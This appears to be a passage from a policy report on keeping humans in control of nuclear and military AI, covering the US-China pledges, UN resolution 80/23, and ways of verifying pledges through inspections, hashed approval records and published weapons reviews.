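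Russia has a better-known system for the same situation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", in the 1980s so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but kept the officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. No reliable public evidence shows whether it now uses AI or still depends on officers in the same way.

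If Hoffman's account still holds, Perimeter is compatible with the wording of Biden and Xi's Lima statement. A duty officer would decide instead of the president, but the statement does not specify which human has to be in control.

### Have Trump and Xi kept the pledge?

Neither government has publicly withdrawn the 2024 statement, but the Trump administration has removed one of the rules behind it. NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden-era framework, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's replacement rules may contain the same ban, possibly in the classified annex.

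A statute still supports human control. In the defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine, or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The provision carries no penalty and deals more with executing a decision than with informing one, but a president cannot rescind it by memorandum.

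Trump and Xi have met several times in 2026 and have talked about AI and nuclear weapons, mostly separately. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of "strategic stability" but did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refer to AI's risks and benefits in general. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

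The closest thing to a renewal came from Shenzhen in November. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the agreement Bessent described would cover the 2024 pledge and go beyond it. But Bessent did not name nuclear weapons, and "involved" is weaker than "control". He also gave two versions of the agreement in the same interview, one covering "any military decisions" and the other "major military actions". A single drone strike might fall under only the first.

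China's account of the meeting does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention armed forces. The leaders may have agreed on more than China published, but so far the only evidence for the wider agreement is one American minister's television interview.

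On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin approved a short joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though it would have been an obvious place to do so and a chance to bring Russia into the pledge. Because the declaration has only four brief points, the omission is weak evidence that anyone refused. The three leaders could still take up the subject in the promised dialogue.

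The American and Chinese positions in December 2026 are therefore best described as neither withdrawn nor clearly repeated. Britain and France have not retracted their 2022 promise either. They made it within the NPT process, which is struggling. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

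### Which steps the pledge covers

In a nuclear launch, satellites and radars detect an apparent attack, staff assess it and prepare options, a leader decides, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. AI could help with any of these steps. The table shows where each text, on a plain reading, requires human control.

| Step | United States, Britain and France, 2022 | United States and China, 2024 |
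|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Yes, if critical to the decision | No |
| Proposing targets and responses | Yes, if critical to the decision | No |
| Deciding to use the weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Sending the order and carrying it out | Yes, where critical | Unclear |

The Western promise covers more because it includes the words "informing and executing". If the unclear entry counts as a no, the two texts share one step out of four. The United States and China therefore agree on the most important step, but China has not matched the American promise on early warning.

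Early warning matters because a leader with full control over a decision can still make a disastrous one in response to a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet system signaled that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so.

Suppose AI software takes over Petrov's job and reports with 98 per cent confidence that 200 missiles are approaching. The president has about ten minutes to respond and orders a counterattack. This is consistent with the 2024 statement, because a human decided. Under the 2022 promise, a human must also take part in assessing the warning. An officer who compares the raw radar and satellite data would clearly meet that requirement, but it is much less clear whether one who only forwards the software's conclusion would. The same problem arises with the operator who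 has 20 seconds to approve each target, but here a mistake could start a nuclear war.

None of the texts bans AI from nuclear systems. The Western governments did not define "critical" either, so each can decide that a piece of software only sorts data and is not critical.

### The General Assembly resolution

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. These systems are usually understood to include early warning and the links that carry orders. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

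"Demanded" is an unusually strong verb for a non-binding text. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's record. The general resolution on military AI received 49 more votes in favour that day.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) found that all the nuclear powers voted against resolution 80/23 or abstained. Britain, France and the United States therefore did not support a resolution that demanded something close to what they had promised three years earlier. The resolution covers all four steps in the table, and their promise does too, at least where an action is critical.

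Differences in scope therefore do little to explain the three Western votes. They may do more to explain the position of China, which had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The resolution's association with nuclear disarmament probably explains part of the vote. Its sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). All six have joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejects. The Assembly opens the resolution by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence might object to this even if it had no plans to automate anything. So might an ally under its protection, such as Japan,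 which abstained.

Nuclear powers also dislike letting others regulate their arsenals, and Mennesson and Harjani see the votes as part of that older dispute. The Western promise of 2022 concerned "sovereign decisions", and a government can keep such a promise while opposing a demand from the Assembly that it do so. Russia makes a similar argument about "responsible" AI when it asks who would judge what is responsible.

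A further reason for the United States, according to Klare, was the same resistance to international controls on AI shown in its vote against the general resolution. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain and France did not oppose that resolution.

The vote suggests that these governments will resist attempts to turn the pledge into a common rule with outside scrutiny, but it is poor evidence that any of them wants AI to launch nuclear weapons. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) similarly argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve. Mennesson and Harjani are more positive and see the resolution as a platform for continued talks. It is unclear whether the Assembly has taken up a successor in its 2026 session.

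### Why the pledge may hold even though nobody can check it

Outsiders could hardly confirm that a government keeps this pledge. Nuclear command systems are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood them could try to disable them. Satellites could not detect a software update that removed a human step, and the same officers might still sit in the same bunker. Even New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, counted missiles, bombers and warheads but did not cover command software. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

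But leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision themselves. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons would take away the greatest power a president or party leader has. It could also misread a radar signal or be deceived by an enemy, and a country that launched by mistake would probably suffer devastating retaliation. These reasons apply in Beijing and Moscow as much as in Washington, and they don't depend on trusting the other side.

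Leaders also have less need to respond quickly if some of their weapons would survive a first strike, as missiles on submarines at sea probably would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that current US policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and respond afterwards. A government that fears its weapons or leaders would not survive has more reason to automate, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. North Korea's 2022 law reflects the same fear. Better missile defences and more accurate conventional weapons could lead other governments to share it.

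Leaders have much less self-interest in keeping humans in charge of the steps before the decision. Every nuclear power would like to detect an attack sooner and understand it faster, and AI may help with both. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued for using AI to inform nuclear decisions more quickly while leaving the decisions to people. A leader could adopt that policy without giving up any authority and still come to depend on software whose errors nobody has time to catch.

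## How could a pledge about military AI be checked?

Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, but a general under pressure to strike faster has less reason to keep a person in every decision. If a state pledged to do so, other governments would want evidence that it was keeping its word. Verification means collecting such evidence and judging whether a state is keeping its commitment. It works only if breaking the pledge leaves a trace, someone outside the state can obtain that trace, and the state tolerates their having it.

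Verification does not have to catch every breach. The American negotiator Paul Nitze, quoted in *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the US research centre CSET, wanted to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond effectively". Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. States still regularly respect some rules that lack it, such as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, as Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. A pledge that cannot be checked may therefore still have some value, but other states have to take it on trust.

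### Missile silos and software

Missile silos are large and can't be moved overnight. The first US–Soviet nuclear treaties relied only on satellites and other national technical means, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Later treaties added inspectors, who mostly counted and measured missiles, sometimes with tape measures. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

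Suppose an air force has drones whose software finds and ranks targets, then waits for a pilot to press a button. An update could remove the wait without changing how the drones look, what they weigh, where they are based or who crews them. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by American and Chinese experts. He says that AI software with military uses is likely to be in civilian networks too, and that a military drone that uses AI is very hard to tell from one that does not.

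Gubrud and Altmann, writing for a group of academics called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, compare the change to throwing a switch and consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. According to Lawfare, a US government commission on AI called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". But *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that states could check at least some bans by combining several methods.

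How easily a pledge can be checked depends largely on what it restricts. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, since most of these vehicles have no room for one. Limits on what a weapon could do are harder to check. The description of autonomous weapons that states agreed on in September 2026 covers any system "capable of" attacking alone, so to show that its drones fell outside the description, a state would have to prove that they couldn't do this. A promise that a person approves each strike is about events, which can leave records for inspectors to check.

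### Evidence outsiders can collect by themselves

Published documents are the easiest evidence to get. They can show that a ministry has adopted a procedure, named the responsible officials or paid for a test centre. They can't show that anyone follows the procedure. The Pentagon, for example, says nothing publicly about its reviews of autonomous weapons.

Detailed reports are more useful than general ones, even when the details are false, because they are easier to disprove. Baker explains that if a state reports only its total number of missiles, a rival has to know about many of its bases to disprove the figure. If the state reports the number at each base, a visit to one base can show that the report is false. A list of autonomous weapons by military unit would have the same advantage over a national total. Details can also contradict other records. Syria said it had bought large quantities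 of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noted this in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

States can use national technical means, such as satellites and radar, to find factories, count large drones and watch test ranges. Gubrud and Altmann expect the most powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials, which would be difficult to hide. But a satellite image of a drone hitting a truck does not show whether a person or software chose the target. Monitoring radio signals might help, because a drone that attacks without a radio link may be operating autonomously. However, a pilot may be controlling it through a fibre-optic cable, as with some of Russia's drones in Ukraine.

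Spies and defectors can reveal things that satellite images don't show, but no government can count on having a source in the right place. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Outside observation works better for the training of very large AI models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to monitor. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking training runs on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than the checks that worked in nuclear arms control. Neither conclusion helps much with a drone, because its targeting software may need only the chip on board.

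A captured weapon is probably the best physical evidence an outsider can get. Engineers can see whether it has a camera, a radio link and a processor fast enough to recognise targets, and they may be able to recover its software. Mittelsteadt suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a quick first test, but warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Finding an AI chip also doesn't prove that a drone recognises targets, since it may use the chip only to navigate.

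Even a complete examination of a captured drone may not show which mode was on during an attack. Others also have reason to doubt the findings, because the government that captured the drone has a motive to find it illegal. Exported weapons are easier to study because the buyer has the manual and a working example, but the seller can use different software for its own forces.

### Evidence the state has to provide

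A state could invite observers to watch a drone break off an attack on command, which would show that that drone has a working off switch. Repeated demonstrations wouldn't prove that the drone can't attack by itself, because the hosts could leave that mode off. Software can also behave differently during a test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution only while the tests lasted.

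Inspectors could instead examine the drone's software, and Mittelsteadt proposes a way to do this without reading all of its code. The owner divides the system into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. The part that releases weapons goes into a verification zone, and inspectors trace where its orders come from. If every order comes from a human through code they can read, AI elsewhere in the drone cannot fire. If an order could come from a quarantine zone, they must assume AI might send it. A checkpoint between the zones could let navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but block its orders to fire.

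Existing drones would probably need a redesign for this, and their owner could change the code as soon as the inspectors left. One of Mittelsteadt's remedies is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Inspectors could record the hash of the code they examined and compare it with the hash of the code on their next visit, without keeping a copy of the code.

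Legitimate updates also change the hash, and an army at war may update its target recognition every week. Hashing only the code that releases weapons would avoid most of these false alarms, because engineers should rarely need to change it.

A newer idea is to build the check into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip might prove to other states that a drone requires a person in the loop, or even prevent the drone from operating without one. They call the idea "quite speculative". An army could replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war broke out. If the processor only reported on the drone, the owner could also stop the reports at any time.

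States may also be reluctant to use the inspection rights they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place.

### Records that inspectors examine after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid the question of what a drone's software could do. Their proposal is for a treaty that requires a person to select every target and order every attack, with an exception for some purely defensive systems. It would work like this:

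1. The operator's console saves the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. A device with a published design, which they call a "glass box", calculates a hash of this record and adds the time of the order to attack.
3. The state keeps the record. An international body collects only the hashes and times, during regular inspections.
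4. A second glass box, on the weapon, notes when it fires. The order has to come before the shot.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the international body asks for the record and recalculates the hash. If the two hashes differ, someone has altered the record.

A spy who stole all the hashes would learn nothing useful from them. In a later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that such records, together with routine inspections and national intelligence, would be enough to deter cheating.

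That seems optimistic. They concede that it is hard to prove a particular person gave an order. A record can also show that somebody pressed a button without showing that they thought about the decision, though the video would at least reveal whether an operator had only 20 seconds for each target. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors to Sisson's publication, makes the same complaint about many systems that nominally have a human in the loop.

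The proposal also fits poorly with the text that states agreed on in 2026, which allows indirect human control. When a munition searches by itself for four hours, a person gives one order, at launch, and none when it attacks.

### How many records would inspectors have to read?

Suppose State A has promised that a commander will approve each strike. It carries out 400 strikes in a year, and 5 per cent of them, or 20, had no approval. Inspectors choose 60 records at random. Each has a 95 per cent chance of being in order, so:

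chance that all 60 are in order ≈ 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

chance of finding at least one missing approval ≈ 1 − 0.046 ≈ 0.95

The exact figure is slightly higher, at 96.4 per cent, because the inspectors never draw the same record twice. They would catch State A about 19 times out of 20 after reading only 15 per cent of the records. Baker says the IAEA's standard is a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared sites.

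Rarer breaches are much harder to find. If only four of the 400 strikes had no approval, inspectors who read 60 records would have about a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. They would have to read about 210 records to bring that chance back to 95 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the records are genuine and complete. The next table shows the results for the original case, with 20 unapproved strikes, if records are false or missing.

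| What State A does | Chance that 60 records reveal a breach |
|---|---|
| Keeps complete and honest records | 96% |
| Leaves 15 of the 20 strikes out of the register | 57% |
| Leaves out all 20 | 0% |
| Forges all 20 approvals, but inspectors would recognise one forgery in five | 46% |
| Forges all 20 perfectly | 0% |
| Picks the 60 records itself | 0%, if it avoids the 20 |

If State A left out all 20 strikes or forged the approvals perfectly, reading every record in the register would not help either.

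Hashes protect well against later forgery, because State A could not add an approval to a record once the inspectors held its hash. They don't protect against omissions, because a drone without a glass box produces no hash and the register has no gap to show that a strike is missing. Inspectors would have to learn of the strike from outside evidence (wreckage, witnesses or satellite images) before they could ask for its record.

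The IAEA checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq came close to building a bomb at secret ones. Governments later negotiated wider powers for the agency to look for undeclared sites.

### Why states refuse access

An inspection that reassures one government may also help it plan an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically. One state might arm in secret, and another wants to catch it. Giving the monitoring state more access raises the probability that it detects cheating.

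If τ is too low, cheating is worth the risk. Call the lowest level that deters it τ_min. But access also reveals weaknesses, and above some level, τ_max, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping to the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if:

τ_min ≤ τ_max

A stronger temptation to cheat raises τ_min, and τ_max is lower when other secrets are close to what the inspectors examine. The model predicts that if monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

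Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, which spies could monitor. They did not agree to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections to monitor.

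Military AI looks difficult to inspect without exposing secrets. Code that shows whether a person has to approve a strike may also show how to jam or deceive the drone. The random check of 60 records would give a foreign body footage of 60 attacks, which would reveal what the sensors can see and how the commanders work. Gubrud and Altmann would open records only when there is evidence against a particular attack. This would protect the state's secrets better, but inspectors would lose the 95 per cent chance of catching breaches that nobody had suspected.

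Better technology may not solve the problem. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a US-China agreement to monitor the training of large AI models. Daley warns that software good enough to spot a violation can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when inspectors collected it. The inspected state then provides less data, which gives the other side more doubts and a reason to demand more access.

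How much doubt a government will accept is also a political choice. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from technical experts. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

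Daley proposes "filterability" as a design goal, meaning that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what information the inspectors collected and kept. Mittelsteadt's zones and hashes are attempts at this for drones. Daley admits that nobody yet knows whether filterability can work for large computing centres against a hostile state.

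### Confidence-building measures

Some proposals, such as confidence-building measures, ask for much less access. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these measures reduce the risk of conflict through openness and cooperation, without limiting any weapons. If a navy tells its neighbour that 200 armed autonomous boats will hold an exercise near the border on Tuesday, the neighbour is less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack. But it still doesn't know whether a person approves the boats' shots.

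Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, exchange their testing procedures but not their code, and agree on how to communicate when an AI system does something unintended. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 is one such measure. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller version, with shared definitions and a joint review after each incident.

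Others would build on existing rules. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) recommends using the Vienna Document, under which European and other states already exchange military information. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, prefers to start from safety rules for ships and aircraft, though it found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN Secretary-General has asked an advisory board to study such measures in 2026 and 2027, though not only for AI.

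A state could take part in all of these measures and still break every promise it had made about human control. But the measures may make verification easier to accept later. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

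### Four classes of pledge

The means of verification suggest four classes. The pledges in the table are invented.

| Class | Where evidence of a breach would be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable from public documents | Laws, budgets, published orders, or their absence | "We will publish our approval procedure by June" |
| Checkable by outside observation | Satellite images, wreckage, witnesses | "We will station no armed ground robots on the border" |
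| Checkable only with granted access | Code, approval records, test results | "A commander will approve each strike" |
| Not checkable | Nowhere, or nowhere that would settle the question | "We will use AI responsibly" |

A pledge can't be checked if it is too vague for anything to count as a breach. Even a clear pledge, such as a promise that no drone contains a hidden autonomous mode, can be impossible to check.

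A small change in wording can move a pledge from one class to another. If State A also promised to publish the number of its strikes every year, journalists could compare that figure with their own count, and a large gap would suggest that the register was incomplete. Adding "where appropriate" to the promise of approval would make the pledge harder to check, because State A could use the qualifier to excuse all 20 unapproved strikes.

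## Which declared commitments could be checked today?

Twelve commitments recur in the declarations. As states word them, a foreign observer can check only one just by reading, the promise to publish a policy. A captured weapon can disprove another, the promise of an off switch. For six more, the evidence is in files that a government would have to open. The other four produce no evidence that would settle whether a state has kept them.

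| Commitment | Who has made it | Evidence a breach would leave | Who could obtain it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Endorsers of the Political Declaration; China ("policy transparency") | No document | Anyone | Public documents |
| Conduct legal reviews | Parties to Additional Protocol I, including China and Russia; the United States as its own policy | No review file for a weapon in service | Auditors and ministry lawyers | Granted access |
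| Require senior approval | United States; endorsers of the Political Declaration promise senior oversight | A weapon in service that nobody senior signed for | Legislators and auditors | Granted access |
| Train operators | United States, endorsers of the Political Declaration, REAIM signatories of 2026 | No course, or crews who never took it | Auditors; sometimes journalists who talk to former operators | Granted access |
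| Test systems before use | United States, NATO members, REAIM signatories of 2026 | No test report, or unrealistic tests | Testers and auditors | Granted access |
| Keep systems traceable | United States, NATO members, endorsers of the 2024 REAIM text | An output that nobody can reconstruct | Investigators who have the logs | Granted access |
| Be able to deactivate them | United States, NATO members, endorsers of the Political Declaration | A weapon with no means of stopping it | Whoever captures or buys one | Outside observation |
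| Limit targets, area and duration | United States, Britain and Russia, in different forms | None, because the declarations name no maximum | Nobody | Not checkable |
| Keep accountability within the chain of command | United States, NATO members, REAIM signatories of 2026; all CCW parties in the September text | An unlawful attack that nobody investigates | Witnesses see the attack, but only investigators and courts see the file | Granted access |
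| Share information or report incidents | REAIM signatories of 2026; the United States and China, through their planned AI channel | Silence, which "national security" excuses | Nobody | Not checkable |
| Refrain from a class of weapon | France and Japan, for "fully autonomous" lethal weapons | Hidden software | Nobody, in most cases | Not checkable |
| Reduce bias | United States, NATO members, endorsers of the Political Declaration | Unequal error rates, but no text specifies how unequal is too much | Nobody | Not checkable |

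Some of these entries are debatable, and a small change in wording would move several of them.

### Off switches, limits and forbidden weapons

Engineers can check a promise to be able to stop a munition by taking apart a captured one, because an off switch needs physical parts. If they find no receiver, cable or timer, the owner cannot have kept the promise. Finding a receiver is much weaker evidence that the owner kept it, since the owner may have disabled the receivers in other munitions of the same type.

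What counts as a breach also depends on the wording. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism. A munition that self-destructs after four hours would satisfy that, even if nobody could deactivate it sooner.

Promises to limit area and duration are weaker still, because any limit satisfies them. Every munition is already limited by its fuel, and a commander can limit the area by writing "200 square kilometres" in the order. A more concrete rule would help, such as limiting targets to those that are military by nature. Earlier drafts contained this rule, but the chair's draft of July 2026 did not. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restore it.

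The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. Under existing law, an attacker who hits the bus can claim that soldiers were still using it, and outsiders can rarely disprove that. The ICRC's rule would remove that excuse, because a bus is never military by nature. Investigators would still have to show that an autonomous weapon hit the bus, which is hard, but they would no longer have to find out who was on board.

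France's refusal of fully autonomous weapons is hard to check because whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on what its software can do. Japan has declared only an intention, which is even harder to check. The funding ban in the EU's Defence Fund regulation is a better model. The Commission screens the proposals and the European Court of Auditors can examine how the EU spent the money, so the evidence is held by institutions that are not trying to buy the weapon.

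### Has the Pentagon's senior review ever been used?

According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, nearly seven years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, that no weapon had yet required the senior review.

That has two possible explanations, and outsiders had no way to tell which was right. The United States may have built no weapon of the kind the review was for, so the promise had not yet applied. Or the exemptions and the "semi-autonomous" category may have covered everything it did build, which would make the promise worth very little.

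Congress has since given itself better evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three duties that it has imposed by law on the defence secretary:

- to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and explain the reasons;
- to report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons;
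- to notify Congress of any waiver of the senior review.

The duty to report waivers fills a real gap in the directive.

A committee's staff could use these duties together. They might pick a budgeted drone that can find and attack targets by itself, then look for it in the annual report. If it is missing, they look for a waiver notice. If there is no notice either, the drone is exempt, the Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous, or the Pentagon has broken its own rule, and the committee can ask which. A foreign government cannot make this check unless Congress publishes the reports.

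The 30-day rule also applies to the overdue rewrite of the directive. If the Pentagon had replaced the directive by the 3 September deadline without telling the public, it should still have told the committees by early October.

### Legal reviews: the best case

The legal review of new weapons is the declared commitment most likely to be checkable today. More than 170 states have a treaty duty to conduct these reviews, and armed forces were conducting them long before AI. A government could also show that it has a review procedure without revealing anything about a weapon.

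The CCW text became firmer on reviews while weakening elsewhere. At the start of 2026, a few participants complained that the draft treated reviews, testing and training as recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the group that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes reviews a legal obligation. The September text uses "must" for reviews, though Turkey and other states outside the protocol can read this as adding nothing to their duties.

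Most parties to the protocol are not known to conduct the weapons reviews it requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, which is less than one for every eight parties. The estimate dates from 2019 and cannot include states that review weapons in secret, so the true number may be higher. Still, *International Law and Weapons Review* (Jevglevskaja) also finds that states have implemented Article 36 poorly, and an expert report quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2024) calls the practice "far from universal".

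| States | Duty under Article 36 | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Yes | They conduct reviews and have described their procedures |
| United States | No | It conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has described its procedure |
| Israel | No | It conducts reviews |
| Russia | Yes | It claims a "nationwide system" but has not named the body in charge |
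| China | Yes | It has not said who conducts its reviews |
| India, Pakistan, Turkey | No | Buchan knows of no state outside the protocol that conducts reviews, apart from the United States and Israel |

The table is not a full list; Australia, for example, also conducts reviews. The nine states that have described their procedures are those in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which draws on a questionnaire sent to the authorities in each country. The answers explain who reviews a weapon, how the state interprets its duty and what methods the reviewers use. They are useful, but they are the governments' own accounts, are now nine years old and don't show whether a particular drone passed review.

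The secrecy goes back to the 1970s. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* recounts that some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons while drafting the protocol, but the idea won little support. Each state became responsible for assessing its own weapons instead. Article 36 (2016), the disarmament group named after the provision, points out that no international body oversees these reviews and no agreed standards exist for conducting them.

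This makes a breach hard to prove. According to Buchan, a state does not need a standing committee, because one official can do the review, and in principle so can a commander in the field with a legal adviser. An outsider who finds no review office therefore has not shown that the state conducts no reviews.

A state that publishes its weapons review procedure is easier to catch breaking it, which gives states less reason to publish. US directives require a legal review of every new or modified weapon and put an authorised attorney in charge of it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If the Pentagon fielded a new armed drone without an attorney's opinion, it would have broken a specific, public rule.

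AI makes reviews harder because reviewers have to understand how engineers trained a system and what the test results mean. Even the developers of a neural network cannot always explain why it acts as it does. Buchan doubts that a commander and a legal adviser could manage this on the battlefield. The CCW group also left open the question of when a system that keeps learning needs another review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for an answer in the review of cyber weapons, which also change over time.

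The ICRC published a guide to legal reviews in 2006, which Buchan still relies on. It covers the technical information that reviewers need and recommends that lawyers work with military, medical, environmental and weapons experts, but it offers little on software that learns. The Australian government has since convened three expert meetings on autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. At the Geneva meeting, government experts presented their countries' practice, which *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises. UNIDIR has also prepared a field manual with realistic scenarios and legal questions, according to UNODA. Using the guidance and attending the meetings are voluntary, so the states that others most want to check can opt out.

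### What a ministry could publish about its reviews

A minimum disclosure could be short. Each year, a defence ministry would publish:

- which office conducts the reviews, and which official can stop a weapon;
- at what stage the review takes place, and which later changes trigger another one;
- how many reviews it finished, and how many ended in approval, approval with conditions or rejection;
- for every type of weapon in service that can attack by itself, the date of the latest review.

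Suppose State A reports 12 reviews for a year in which its budget shows 15 new types of weapon entering service, leaving three to explain. The lawyers may have reviewed those three a year earlier, and for autonomous weapons the published dates would show this. If the ministry also published a hash of each review on the day it was finished, it could not write the review after an accident and backdate it.

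Governments would object that even a count can reveal a secret programme. They could leave a weapon out until it enters service, when rivals are likely to notice it anyway. The harder problem is judging quality, because a list of dates shows that lawyers looked at a weapon but not how carefully. The number of rejections is not a good guide either, because a ministry that has never rejected a weapon may have timid lawyers, or its engineers may consult them early.

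Several governments have already described their procedures, so they would mainly need to add the numbers and dates. As far as outsiders know, no government publishes the whole list.

### What American auditors have found

A ministry that refuses to open its files to foreigners may still have to open them to state auditors who do not answer to it. Anyone abroad can read what these auditors publish, and can use it to partly check commitments that would normally require access to the files.

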